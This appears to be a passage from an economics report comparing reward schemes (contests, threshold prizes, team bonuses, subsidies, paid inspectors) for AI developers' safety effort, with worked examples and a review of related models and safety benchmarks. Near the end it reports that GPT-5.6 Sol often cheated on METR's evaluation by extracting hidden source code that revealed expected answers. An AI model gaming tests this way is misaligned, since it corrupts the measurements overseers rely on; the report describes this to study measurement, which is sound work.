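Finally, the developers have equal chances in the race. If everyone already knows who will win the race, the average gap is still M when the developers have equal chances in the safety contest, but their incentives differ. For the leader, the safety prize is worth only (1 − 2β) × D, or 0.8 × D, because winning it widens a lead the leader already dislikes. For the follower, it is worth (1 + 2α) × D, or 1.6 × D, because winning it closes part of the gap. The prize therefore motivates the follower twice as strongly as the leader, whose system is more advanced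 and may be more dangerous.

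## Which reward schemes avoid the cost of inequality?

A contest pays two equally careful developers different amounts, because the difference gives them a reason to work. A designer could instead pay each developer for its own performance, or pay both for what they achieve together. Their payments would then differ less or not at all, so the designer would owe them less compensation for inequality. But these schemes have requirements that a contest doesn't, such as a measure of safety that a court would accept, or a deposit from each developer.

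The comparison uses the standard two-developer example, without the commercial race. Envy (α) is 0.3, compassion (β) is 0.1, each random error lies between −1 and 1, first-best effort is 1, and money is in tens of millions of dollars. Both developers make first-best effort under every scheme, so together they spend 1 and prevent harm worth 2. The figures are this report's own calculations.

### Seven ways to buy the same effort

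A contest needs a spread of 1.67 to elicit first-best effort, which creates an inequity cost of 0.67. This cost is high partly because a developer that wins narrowly still gets the whole spread.

Pay per unit of measured output treats near-ties more gently. Suppose each developer receives a rate b for each unit of its own measured output. An extra unit of effort earns it b, and also changes how its pay compares with its rival's. Half the time it is behind, and the extra pay relieves envy worth αb. The other half it is ahead, and the extra pay adds βb of compassion. The incentive is therefore

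b × [1 + ½(α − β)] = 1.1b,

and a rate of 0.91 is enough. The two payments now differ only as much as the two random errors do, which is ⅔ of a unit on average. The inequity cost is 0.4 × 0.91 × ⅔ = 0.24.

A designer who can tell how far one developer is ahead, but not how well either did in absolute terms, can also pay each a fixed fee, plus or minus an amount proportional to the lead. *Fairness and Desert in Tournaments* (Gill and Stone, 2006) analyses this scheme for workers. The total payment is fixed in advance, as in a contest. In the standard example, the scheme has to pay 0.83 per unit of lead, and the inequity cost is 0.44.

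Whether this beats a contest depends only on the random errors. The inequity cost is lower than a contest's if

2 × g(0) × (average difference between the two errors) < 1.

Gill and Stone derive this condition for workers with a different concern about fairness, but it also applies to inequity aversion. The left-hand side is 0.67 in the example and 0.64 for normal (bell-shaped) errors of any size. A contest does better only when extreme errors are common, because a single extreme error can make payments very unequal if they depend on the size of the lead.

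With a threshold prize, each developer that meets an absolute standard receives V. Suppose the designer sets the standard so that 90% of developers making first-best effort pass. Passing earns a developer V in money. It also spares the developer 0.3V of envy if its rival passes (a 90% chance), but the developer loses 0.1V to compassion if its rival fails, so passing is worth 1.26V in total. An extra 0.1 of effort raises the chance of passing by 5 percentage points and costs about 0.1, so V has to be 1.59 to elicit first-best effort. The payments differ only when one developer passes and the other fails, which happens 18% of the time. Envy and compassion then total 0.4V across the two developers, so the expected inequity cost is 0.4 × 1.59 × 0.18 = 0.11.

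If the designer lowers the standard until every developer that makes the effort passes, the payments are always equal and the inequity cost is zero. A team bonus, which pays both developers the same amount based on their joint result, also has no inequity cost.

| Scheme | Inequity cost | Total payment with deposits | Total payment without deposits | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
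| Contest | 0.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 | A ranking |
| Pay by size of lead | 0.44 | 1.44 | 3.33 | A measure of the lead; deposits |
| Threshold prize, 35% pass | 0.35 | 1.35 | 1.35 | A verifiable standard |
| Pay per unit | 0.24 | 1.24 | 1.82 | A verifiable absolute measure |
| Threshold prize, 90% pass | 0.11 | 1.11 | 2.86 | A verifiable standard; deposits |
| Threshold prize, all pass | 0 | 1.00 | 3.08 | A verifiable standard; deposits; a known limit on errors |
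| Team bonus | 0 | 1.00 | 4.00 | A verifiable joint measure; deposits; an outside funder |

A deposit is money a developer hands over at the start and may lose. With deposits, the designer pays only for effort and inequity, so the scheme with the lowest inequity cost is also the cheapest. Without deposits, no payment can fall below zero, and the schemes with the least inequality become the most expensive. Four of the seven schemes then cost more than 2, the value of the effort.

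For a designer who can't take deposits, the cheapest scheme in the table is a standard so hard that only about 35% of developers pass, even though all of them make first-best effort. The prize for passing is 1.92, but the designer seldom has to pay it. This standard costs less than the contest, but it needs an absolute measure that both sides will accept. The designer would also have to explain why most developers received nothing after doing everything asked of them.

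### The catch in the two schemes with no inequity cost

When every developer that makes full effort passes, one that does slightly less risks failing while its rival passes. If it fails, it loses the prize V and suffers envy worth 0.3V, so V has to be 1.54. Both developers win the prize every time, so the designer pays 3.08 for effort that costs 1.

Deposits avoid the cost of inequality. Each developer puts up $10.4 million, and a developer that passes gets its deposit back plus $5 million. Each still has $15.4 million at stake, but the designer spends only what the effort costs. A large company could afford the deposit, but a start-up might not be able to, and both would want to be sure that the designer wouldn't find a reason to keep it.

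The scheme also requires a known limit on the errors. In the example, no error is worse than −1, so a developer that makes an effort of 1 is certain to reach a standard of zero. Bell-shaped errors have no such limit. With the same standard deviation as in the example, a standard that 99% pass would need a prize of about $167 million, because slightly less effort would barely change the chance of passing. The inequity cost would still be 0.13, because the few who failed would miss such a large prize.

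The team bonus has a different problem, free-riding, which the economist Bengt Holmström analysed in 1982. If the two developers split the value of the harm they prevent equally, each gets 50 cents for every extra dollar's worth it prevents, so each stops at an effort of 0.5, half the first-best level. To make first-best effort, each developer has to gain the full value of what it adds, but if they divide only what they produce, their shares can't add up to more than one.

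An outside funder can avoid the cost of inequality by paying each developer a dollar for every dollar of harm they jointly prevent. With two developers, the funder pays $40 million on average for harm prevention worth $20 million, and with five it would pay $5 for every $1 of harm prevented. It could recover most of this by charging each of the two developers $15 million to enter, which would reduce its average spending to $10 million. But depending on measurement errors, it could gain as much as $30 million or lose as much as $50 million. It would also save $2 for every dollar by which it understated the measured result, which gives it a reason to cheat that a contest would remove.

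A joint target always keeps payments equal and needs no deposits. The designer could promise each developer $36 million if their joint measured result reached 2.9, which happens about 15% of the time when both make first-best effort. The average cost is 1.1, only slightly more than the cost of the effort itself. But a developer that expects its rival to idle will idle too, because it would have almost no chance of reaching the target alone. Both working and both idling are therefore equilibria.

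### When the tests are unexpectedly hard

So far, each developer's measurement error has been independent of the other's. Suppose the tests also turn out harder or easier than expected, which moves both measured results up or down together by 0.5 with equal probability. This doesn't change the ranking or the size of the lead, so a contest and paying by the lead cost the same as before. Pay per unit and the team bonus still provide the same incentives at the same average cost, but the total payment is less predictable.

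A threshold prize does worse. If the designer leaves the standard at zero, a quarter of the developers making first-best effort fail in a hard year, so payoffs become unequal again. Lowering the standard by 0.5 lets them all pass, but a developer that makes no effort then always passes in an easy year. Effort then affects the result only half the time, so the prize has to double. Without deposits, the total payment rises from 3.08 to 6.15.

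### Should pay depend on a rival's success?

The table covers only a few of the possible schemes. In *Moral Hazard and Other-Regarding Preferences*, Itoh (2003) looks for the cheapest contract that gets two inequity-averse workers to make an effort. Each worker's project either succeeds or fails, a worker who makes the effort succeeds with probability p, and the employer can't charge either worker.

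With selfish workers, many contracts tie for cheapest, including one that pays each worker for their own success alone. A slight concern about the other's pay is enough to break the tie, and the best contract then almost always makes a worker's pay depend on the other's result. If

β / α > p / (1 − p),

the employer does best with a team contract, which pays both workers when both projects succeed and nobody otherwise. If the inequality goes the other way, it should pay a worker who succeeds while the other fails. When the workers are strongly inequity averse, it should also pay something when both succeed.

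With the example's α and β, the team contract is best only if p is below 25%. With the averages from Nunnari and Pozzi's pooled estimates, the limit is about 41%. If developers have no compassion, which seemed the most reasonable assumption for companies, the team contract is never the cheapest.

This looks like the opposite of Grund and Sliwka's result because the employer here can't charge workers. Workers' envy can therefore lower the employer's costs, as in Demougin and Fluet's contest with limited liability. Itoh shows that more envy stops saving the employer money once workers are inequity averse enough to consider leaving.

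Team pay looks better if workers compare their pay after subtracting the cost of effort. A worker who idles while a colleague works hard then comes out ahead, even though both receive the same bonus, and a compassionate worker dislikes being ahead. The bonus needed to prevent idling therefore falls by a fraction β, or 10% in the example. If compassion is strong enough, the employer can prevent idling without paying more than the effort costs.

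Pedro Rey-Biel's 2008 model assumes that the employer can observe effort. According to *Optimal Group Incentives with Social Preferences and Self-Selection* (Teyssier 2010), the best contract in this model may be a team contract that would make pay very unequal if one worker failed to cooperate. Inequity-averse workers may then work harder than selfish ones. As long as both workers cooperate, the threat is never carried out and costs nothing. If the measure of effort were noisy, the designer would sometimes carry out the threat against a developer that had done its part.

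Common shocks strengthen the case for relative pay, but don't always make it the best scheme. In a version of Itoh's model where good luck sometimes makes both projects succeed whatever the workers do, relative pay is best for selfish workers, but team pay can still be best for compassionate ones if such luck is rare. Bartling (2011), in *Relative performance or team evaluation?*, also finds that team contracts can be optimal for inequity-averse workers whose results are positively correlated. He offers this as a reason employers use relative pay less often than standard theory predicts.

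### Letting developers choose

A designer who doesn't know how much each developer dislikes inequality could offer several schemes and let each developer choose. Teyssier studies this in a labour market with selfish and inequity-averse workers. Firms pay each pair of workers a share of their joint output and decide how unequally to divide it. A worker's chance of getting the larger part equals their share of the pair's total effort.

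Selfish workers do best when the winner takes everything. Strongly inequity-averse workers prefer to split the money equally, and those in between prefer a mild contest. In equilibrium, some firms offer the contract that suits selfish workers, others offer the one that suits inequity-averse workers, and each worker joins the matching kind of firm, even if firms can't tell the workers apart. When firms can't tell them apart, workers who split equally have to cooperate less than they otherwise could, because a team that worked too well would attract selfish workers.

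Equal sharing brings back the free-rider problem, since two selfish workers make only half the effort that would be best for the pair. Inequity-averse workers in Teyssier's model can do better because they compare pay minus effort costs and dislike exploiting a hard-working partner. But if the strength of that dislike, β, is 0.1, they can sustain at most 56% of the best effort, and they need a β of at least 0.5 to reach all of it. A company with a β of zero would make at most 50% of the best effort.

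Sorting also needs enough participants. Teyssier assumes an unlimited number of workers and firms, so that everyone can find a partner of the same type. With only a handful of leading AI developers, one that prefers equal sharing might not find another that does.

### How many prizes?

If the designer keeps the contest, it can still change how many developers win. With more than two contestants, Fehr and Schmidt divide the envy and compassion that each comparison causes by the number of rivals. Suppose that k of n developers each receive a prize V and the rest receive nothing. Each of the n − k losers is behind k winners, and each winner is ahead of n − k losers, so the total inequity cost is

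(α + β) × V × k(n − k) / (n − 1).

For a given prize, the cost of inequality is lowest when either one developer wins or all but one do, and highest when about half win. A smaller prize can elicit first-best effort when there are more winners, because losing hurts more when most rivals have won and winners feel less compassion when few have lost.

With five developers that have the example's preferences, costs and errors, first-best effort costs 2.5 in total and prevents harm worth 5.

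| Winners out of five | Each prize | Inequity cost | Total payment with deposits | Total payment without deposits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.05 | 0.82 | No equilibrium | No equilibrium |
| 2 | 1.86 | 1.12 | 3.62 | 3.72 |
| 3 | 1.70 | 1.02 | 3.52 | 5.11 |
| 4 | 1.57 | 0.63 | 3.13 | 6.27 |

A single prize fails here because a developer that works as hard as its rivals wins one time in five. That chance is worth 0.4 in utility, but the effort lowers its utility by 0.5, so it would do better to make no effort. With larger random errors, a single prize could work.

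As with the threshold prize, the choice depends on whether the designer can take deposits. A designer who can should reward every developer except the last. Without deposits, it is better to reward two developers, because four prizes cost more than the effort is worth.

People may also compare themselves with the group's norm rather than with each rival. *The psychology of prizes* (Ryvkin and Wu, 2024) describes a 2010 model by Noah Lim in which contestants compare their payoff with the most common one. If most contestants win, the most common payoff is the prize, so losers fall behind. If most lose, it is zero, and nobody falls behind. In this model, a contest draws extra effort from people who hate falling behind only if more than half of the contestants can win. In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, the extra effort grows gradually with the number of winners instead of appearing at the halfway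 point.

### Contestants who hate losing

A developer might also mind losing a prize it could have won, whatever its rival received. Economists call this loss aversion when losses weigh more heavily than gains of the same size. A contest then has to compensate developers for likely disappointment.

Ryvkin and Wu study how to divide a fixed budget among ranked contestants who compare their prize with the others they might have won. When the prizes are equal, loss aversion reduces effort if fewer than half the contestants can win and raises it if more than half can. The best number of prizes therefore never falls as loss aversion grows, and often rises. With 15 contestants and one common kind of error distribution, the best number rises from one to eight.

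With errors like those in the standard example, however, a single prize remains best at every level of loss aversion they consider. Their contest has no negative prizes, and they assume that nobody wants to drop out. Sharing prizes can therefore help the designer only by raising effort, because the designer never has to compensate anyone for entering. Their result is thus a poor guide to the cost of a voluntary contest.

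*Robust prizes in all-pay contests with loss aversion* (Ryvkin and Wu, 2026), a later paper by the same economists, lets contestants stay out. It starts from a 2020 result by Dawei Fang, Thomas Noe and Philipp Strack, who showed that a fixed budget draws the most effort when everyone except the last-placed contestant gets an equal prize. Their result holds if contestants are identical, each extra unit of effort costs at least as much as the one before, and the ranking contains no errors. Ryvkin and Wu find that the same division is best under moderate loss aversion, even when the designer knows little about what effort costs.

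When contestants are strongly loss-averse, the one who finishes last should receive a prize too. Ryvkin and Wu measure loss aversion by θ, the weight of the psychological part of utility times the amount by which losses outweigh gains. The bottom prize should be zero when θ is at most 1. With five contestants, a $10 million purse and a θ of 3, the designer should pay $2.35 million to each of the top four and $0.59 million to the last. Each contestant then enters with a probability of only about 90%. A larger bottom prize would attract more contestants but leave less money to reward effort.

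These findings support rewarding everyone except the last-place contestant, but they leave out measurement error. A contestant can escape last place when rankings are exact by doing slightly more than one other contestant. But when rankings are noisy, some hard-working developers finish last by bad luck, and the designer has to pay for several prizes that add little incentive.

### Contestants who want what they deserve

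Inequity-averse developers dislike a gap in pay even if the winner worked harder. Gill and Stone assume instead that people want what they deserve, which they measure by the average payment that their effort would earn against their rival's. Someone who receives less than this suffers more than someone who receives more enjoys it. If P is the chance of winning and v is the spread, the concern for desert costs each contestant

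desert strength × v × P × (1 − P).

The cost is greatest when both contestants have an even chance of winning, because one must win and the other lose although neither deserves more. At that point, slightly more or less effort doesn't change the cost, so a concern for desert doesn't make equally matched contestants work harder, whereas envy does. But they still need compensation for the cost. If the strength of the concern for desert is 0.3 in the standard example, the contest designer does best to induce an effort of 0.85, which is again below the first-best level.

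Applying the same assumption to the other schemes changes their order. At first-best effort and a desert strength of 0.3, the total costs would be:

| Scheme | Cost of undeserved results |
|---|---|
| Contest | 0.30 |
| Pay by size of lead | 0.20 |
| Team bonus | 0.20 |
| Pay per unit | 0.15 |
| Threshold prize, 90% pass | 0.09 |
| Threshold prize, all pass | 0 |

The team bonus now costs more than pay per unit. Both developers always receive the same amount, but an error in measuring either one changes both payments. Only the threshold that everyone passes gives each developer exactly what it expects for its effort.

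Gill and Stone find that when the concern for desert is strong enough, one of two identical contestants may work hard while the other gives up, because each finds the result easier to accept when the harder worker is likely to win. In the standard example, equal first-best effort is no longer an equilibrium once desert strength exceeds 0.5. A safety contest in which one developer gives up would fail even if the other did more than its share.

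### Weakening the comparison

A designer can also keep the same prizes but give developers less reason to compare them. Grund and Sliwka consider a firm that can promote the winner to run either their current department or a different one. They assume that people compare themselves most with close colleagues, so moving the winner to another department weakens both envy and compassion.

With fixed wages, the firm gets more effort by promoting people within their own department, because they work hard to avoid taking orders from a former colleague. But when the firm has to keep the job attractive, it does better to move winners to another department, unless retraining them costs more than the move saves. In the safety example, halving both α and β would reduce the inequity cost of first-best effort from 0.67 to 0.36. The designer would then choose an effort of 0.82 instead of 0.67.

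AI companies are harder to separate, since they sell to the same customers and hire from the same pool of engineers. Keeping the payments secret wouldn't help in a two-developer contest, because a developer that knows both prizes can work out its rival's prize from its own. Secrecy might work better with many contestants and several sizes of prize, but outsiders would then find it harder to check that the designer had paid out everything it promised. An auditor could confirm the total without revealing who received what.

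The designer could also pair developers that rarely compare themselves with each other, such as a maker of chatbots and a maker of warehouse robots. They would probably envy each other less, but their safety work would be harder to rank on a common measure.

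## What do models of rewards for AI safety find?

Economists developed most of the schemes above for workers. A smaller literature models rewards for AI companies directly, usually with players who care only about their own payoffs. The rewards range from a bonus for the safer of two AI models to payments for the inspectors who check them.

### A bonus for the safer model

*Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) combines a threshold with a contest. A regulator lets a company release its model only if the model meets a safety standard. It then pairs the approved models at random, and the company with the safer model in each pair receives a bonus, such as a tax credit or faster approval. Companies that lose can't recover what they spent on safety, so the contest is an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays but only the highest wins.

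With the standard alone, a company spends just enough to meet it, because doing better earns nothing more. If permission to release the model is worth less than that cost, the company doesn't take part.

The bonus gives companies a reason to exceed the standard. Each knows what the bonus is worth to itself, but only how that value is distributed among its rivals. Its best choice is

spending = cost of the standard + (chance of winning × average value of the bonus to the rivals it beats).

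This is just enough to outbid every rival that values the bonus less, so spending more would be a waste.

Suppose meeting the standard costs 0.5, on a scale where 1 is the most that release and the bonus together could be worth to any company. One company values release at 0.6 and the bonus at 0.2. With the uniform distributions from one of Bornstein and colleagues' examples, it spends about 0.555 and wins the bonus 55% of the time. Its expected gain rises from 0.1 under the standard alone to 0.155. A company that values release at only 0.46 would stay out under the standard alone, but takes part when it has a chance of winning the bonus.

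Bornstein and colleagues report that the bonus raises participation by about 15% and spending on compliance by about 20%. They calculated both figures from their formulas, not from the behavior of real companies. The gain in participation disappears when the standard is very cheap, because everyone takes part anyway, or very expensive, because nobody does. The gain in spending also depends on the standard's cost. With uniform distributions, it averages 19% when the standard costs 0.25 and 12% when it costs 0.5.

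The extra spending isn't cheap either. In the second case, the regulator hands out bonuses worth about 0.13 per company and gets about 0.06 of additional safety spending in return. Companies keep the rest as profit. (A bonus such as faster approval may cost the regulator less than it is worth to the company.)

These figures are approximate because the formula counts as rivals some companies that would do better to stay out. The paper's only data on real models come from a test of the assumption that safer models cost more. Bornstein and colleagues trained image classifiers to identify gender and measured how far error rates differed between racial groups. When they raised the minority share of the training data from 5% to 50%, the average score for this difference fell from 22.6 to 9.4. Making a classifier fairer in this way therefore costs more if minority data are expensive to collect,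 as the researchers assume.

### Rewards paid by rivals

Companies could also reward each other. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models an earlier version of the race in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment. A safe company again moves at a speed of 1 and an unsafe one moves faster, at 1.5 for example, but an unsafe winner may lose everything in a disaster.

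Companies in the model tend to copy whichever strategy earns more. If unsafe companies develop 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, companies end up safe without any reward when the risk of disaster is above 78%. When the risk is below 33%, unsafe development is better for the companies as a group, because the extra speed outweighs the risk. Between 33% and 78%, they would be better off if they were all safe, but they end up unsafe because a safe company nearly always loses to an unsafe one.

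A company can reward a rival for developing safely by sharing staff or knowledge with it. This speeds the rival up and slows the giver down. Companies that give such rewards do better against unsafe ones than the reverse if

risk of disaster > 1 − (1 + boost to the rival − cost to the giver) / (3 × unsafe speed).

If the boost equals the cost, the right-hand side is still 78% and the reward has no effect. With a boost of 3 and a cost of 1.5, the right-hand side falls to 44%. The reward lets two safe companies move at a speed of 2.5 when they help each other, so being careful no longer slows them down. Above a risk of 78%, they would have developed safely anyway, so the reward only makes them faster. Speed does no harm in this model as long as development is safe, whereas in Gan's scenario faster development leaves less time for safety knowledge to build up.

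The scheme's weakness is that a safe company does even better if it accepts rewards without giving any. Safe companies that don't give rewards therefore replace those that do. Unsafe companies then displace them, and companies that reward each other can in turn displace the unsafe ones. The cycle still reduces unsafe development, even though few companies give rewards at any one time. A government that paid the reward wouldn't have this problem, since it isn't trying to win the race.

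Han and colleagues compare rewards with punishments, in which a safe company slows itself down to slow an unsafe rival. When companies are unsafe but would be better off safe, punishments usually work at least as well as rewards. They can help even when they slow the punisher as much as the rival. Rewards do better only if they are large and speed up the rival much more than they slow the company giving them. But when the risk of disaster is low, strong punishments, unlike rewards, suppress fast development that would have benefited the companies overall. Han and colleagues therefore prefer rewards when nobody knows how large the risk is, and punishments when it is clearly high.

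### Paying the inspectors

A government could instead pay someone to catch unsafe companies. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) adds private regulators to the same kind of race. Every AI company has to hire one, and each regulator chooses between superficial inspections, which catch no unsafe companies, and thorough ones, which catch 60% of them but cost 1 more. Companies that are caught must slow down. Companies can see how thorough the inspections are before they decide whether to be safe.

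The obvious way to reward a regulator is to pay it for each unsafe company it catches. The alternative, which Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive, is to pay every regulator in advance and take the money back if it misses an unsafe company. With a payment of 1.2, regulators earn the following for each company they inspect:

| How companies behave | Bounty, thorough | Bounty, superficial | Vigilant, thorough | Vigilant, superficial |
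|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe only if inspections are thorough | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1.00 | 0 | 0.20 | 1.20 |

The first row shows why bounties fail. Thorough inspections deter companies from being unsafe, which leaves the regulator with no violators to catch. It has paid for its equipment but earns no bounties, so it returns to superficial inspections and companies become unsafe again. A larger bounty wouldn't change this. A vigilant incentive pays the regulator for deterring companies, and works as long as the payment covers the extra cost of thorough inspections.

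The other rows show its limits. If companies are unsafe whatever regulators do, thorough inspections lose money and regulators stop investing in them. Bova and colleagues see an advantage in this. Companies are hardest to deter when the risk of disaster is low and the gain in speed is large, and society may then prefer them to hurry. A government that ran the same inspections itself would deter more unsafe development, but it would also slow companies down when doing so did more harm than good. If companies are always safe, superficial inspections pay best, so regulators grow complacent and some companies become unsafe again.

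The government also has to find out which companies the regulators missed, and in the model it always does. If it found only half of them, a superficial regulator would keep its payment half the time, and the payment would have to exceed 2 instead of 1 to make thorough inspections worthwhile.

### Who should get a subsidy?

Some companies already pay for safety because accidents drive customers away. In Tsoy's model, the businesses that use a language model lose these customers. They can make the model safer for their own purposes, or pay a higher fee to a provider that has already made it safer. Competition makes them spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, because each hopes to take customers from the others. The provider may spend too little.

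Subsidizing the provider may not make the model any safer. Suppose each business wants a total of 100 units of safety work. If the provider contributes 40, the business adds the other 60. If a subsidy raises the provider's contribution to 70, the business adds only 30 and the total stays at 100. The subsidy makes the model safer only if it raises the provider's contribution above 100, at which point the businesses add nothing.

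Subsidizing the businesses is better as long as they still do some of the safety work. If the chance of an accident halves whenever safety work doubles, a subsidy that halves the cost of that work makes businesses want 41% more of it. Fines that double the cost of an accident have the same effect. Fines don't require public money, but they reduce profits and may discourage businesses from using the model.

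Choosing whom to subsidize is harder when developers race each other. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) studies a race in which companies buy computing power and divide their resources between performance and safety. A large enough subsidy to a single company can make the probability of disaster as low as the government likes. A smaller subsidy is often better spent on the more productive company than on its rivals.

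Subsidizing the most careful company usually makes a disaster less likely if that company is much more careful than its rivals, meaning it thinks safety is much harder to achieve. If it is only somewhat more careful, the subsidy often makes a disaster more likely. A government would therefore have to judge how much more careful one company is than another, rather than just rank them.

A tax on computing power isn't a reliable substitute. If all companies are alike, raising the price of computing power makes them safer only if extra resources improve performance faster than they improve safety.

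### A fee on cooperation

Except for rewards and punishments between rivals, the proposals so far need a government that can tax, subsidize or ban. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, looks for a scheme that companies would join voluntarily. A matchmaker helps pairs of companies share computing power, data and research, and charges them a fee. The fee equals the extra damage expected from the deal speeding up the race, and it funds AI safety research. Economists call such a charge Pigouvian, after Arthur Pigou, who proposed taxing activities for the harm they do to others.

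Kapelko builds on a 2025 model by Tan in which companies launch powerful AI even though they expect to lose from it. For example, suppose launching costs 1, a disaster costs each company 20, and the AI has an 80% chance of working safely. If it works, the first company to launch gets 80% of its value and the other gets 20%. Once that value exceeds 2.1, a company would rather launch first than let its rival do so. But it doesn't expect to gain from launching until the value reaches 7.8. Between those two values, each company launches because it would lose even more if the other went first.

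Safety research narrows this range, and with these numbers the range disappears when the probability that the AI works safely reaches 98.3%. Kapelko proves that the matchmaker's fund can raise the probability to that level in finite time, provided companies keep making deals and the research doesn't speed up the race too much. If little safety research would happen without the fund, doubling the rate of deals shortens the time needed by only 29%.

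The proof assumes that companies will keep making deals. Kapelko expects the gains from cooperation to exceed any reasonable fee by a wide margin, but the paper's formulas suggest otherwise when a disaster would be very harmful. Suppose the companies in the example do ten years of safety research before launching and the value of the AI grows by 10% a year. The fee then exceeds the gain from a deal unless the two companies' projects are worth at least 6.4 on average. For most of the range from 2.1 to 7.8, no company would sign up, and the fund would receive nothing. More productive cooperation doesn't help, because it raises the fee and the gain in the same proportion.

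The money can also do harm, because some research that makes AI safer also makes it more capable, which brings the launch closer. Kapelko shows that if this effect is strong enough, no amount of funding can make safety research outpace capabilities. In a stricter version of the calculation, even a small effect makes very large amounts of funding counterproductive. Kapelko therefore proposes that the matchmaker fund only projects whose results are weakly correlated with general capability.

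### What would envy and compassion change?

In the models by Bornstein, Han, Bova, Tsoy, Kapelko and their co-authors, companies don't lose utility when a rival earns more. Companies in the two evolutionary models, Han's and Bova's, compare payoffs only to decide whose strategy to copy. The effects of envy and compassion described here are therefore inferences from the published formulas, and none of these papers tests them. As before, α is 0.3 and β is 0.1.

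In the auction, envy would raise spending and lower participation. Suppose each company compares its bonus with that of the rival it is paired with, and values both at what the bonus would be worth to itself. Winning instead of losing is then worth 20% more, so companies spend 20% more on exceeding the standard. But the loser also suffers envy, which reduces the benefit of the bonus scheme from 0.055 to 0.007 for the company that values the bonus at 0.2. Companies with less than an even chance of winning would be better off with the standard alone, and some that the bonus had attracted would drop out. Companies could avoid the comparison only by not releasing a model, so the regulator can impose much of the burden of inequity on them without compensating them.

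Bornstein and colleagues suggest a variation that would reduce this problem, although they propose it because random pairing can be unfair. If the two safest models are paired, one of the companies gets nothing. The regulator could instead rank all the approved models and pay each company a share of the bonus based on its rank, with the middle company getting half. Each company's expected bonus stays the same, and so does a selfish company's incentive. If companies compare themselves with all the others and the bonus is worth the same to each, the average gap between two companies falls by a third.

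In Han and colleagues' race, envy would make safe development slightly harder to achieve. A safe company that loses to an unsafe one dislikes the gap in payoffs as well as losing the prize, and this envy outweighs the unsafe winner's compassion. With an unsafe speed of 1.5, companies become safe without rewards only if the risk of disaster is above 80%, up from 78%. With the large reward described above, this threshold rises from 44% to 51%. (This assumes that when two unsafe companies tie, a disaster ruins both.) The risk above which safe development is better for everyone stays at 33%, because companies that all behave alike share the prize equally.

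If all regulators inspect thoroughly, vigilant incentives pay each of them the same amount, so they create no inequality among regulators, just like a threshold prize that everyone wins. But the companies still race for a single large prize, and envy makes losing it worse, so regulators would probably have to catch a larger share of unsafe companies to deter the rest.

The businesses in Tsoy's model are identical and earn the same profits, so a subsidy paid equally to all of them has no inequity cost. But envy and compassion would make their behavior harder to predict. A business that spent less on safety than its competitors would fall behind and suffer from envy, while one that spent more would get ahead and suffer from compassion. So they might all stay at a safety level somewhat above or below the one selfish businesses would choose. If they have no compassion, only the higher levels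 are possible.

A subsidy to one company creates the most inequality, because the whole amount adds to the gap if the companies start level. The government doesn't have to compensate the other companies, since they can't refuse a payment that goes to someone else. But they may resent it and take more risks, which might offset part of the subsidy's benefit. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, envy raises enmity and so reduces safety.

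In Kapelko's scheme, the two companies in a deal are assumed to split the gain equally, so the gap between them doesn't change. A third company that stays out falls behind both. Envy would make it keener to find a partner, which would bring the fund more money but also speed up the race. If two companies of different sizes bargained over the gain instead of splitting it equally, the one offered the smaller share might refuse a deal that would make it richer.

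## Can safety effort be measured well enough to pay for it?

Every reward scheme so far depends on someone being able to tell a careful developer from a careless one. Existing tests can do this for some narrow properties, such as how readily a model carries out harmful requests, but not yet for safety as a whole. Tests of different risks also often rank the same models differently.

### The price of a noisy measure

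When developers dislike inequality, a noisier measure lowers the effort that the designer chooses. In the standard two-developer example, doubling the random errors cut g(0) from 1/2 to 1/4 and effort from 0.67 to 0.33. For errors of any size, the formula in this example is

second-best effort = 1 − 1 / (6 × g(0)).

If the errors triple, g(0) falls to 1/6 and the contest is no longer worth holding. Selfish developers would still make full effort for a spread of $60 million.

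Reducing the doubled errors to their original size would raise what the designer keeps by $3.3 million, so the designer could spend up to that much on a better measure. One way to do this is to give each developer four tests with the larger errors and average the results, which raises g(0) to about 0.48 and effort to 0.65. This works only if the errors are independent and all four tests measure the same thing.

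### Do safety tests agree?

Even a single test can give very different results depending on how evaluators score it. In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

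A time horizon measures capability, not safety. For safety, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, ran 12 models through four tests. AgentHarm measures whether a model carries out harmful tasks. AgentDojo and InjecAgent measure whether it obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page or email. ODCV-Bench measures whether it breaks ethical or legal rules to reach a target. Four of the models got these scores, where 0 is safest and 1 is least safe:

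| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.67 |

If OpenAI and Anthropic had entered these two models in a contest, Anthropic would have won on ODCV-Bench. The difference on AgentHarm is far too small to pick a winner, and the models tie on the other two tests. xAI's Grok would have beaten both on AgentDojo, where it was the safest of all 12 models, but it was the least safe on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench. The four tests' rankings agreed no more than would be expected by chance (Kendall's W was 0.10, where 0 is no agreement and 1 is full agreement).

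The tests can disagree without being bad, because they cover different risks and 10 of the 12 models tied at zero on InjecAgent, which left few differences in rank to compare. Within AgentDojo, models ranked in much the same order on banking, travel and office chat tasks. So the measure may be fairly precise once the designer has picked a test, but the choice of test strongly affects who wins.

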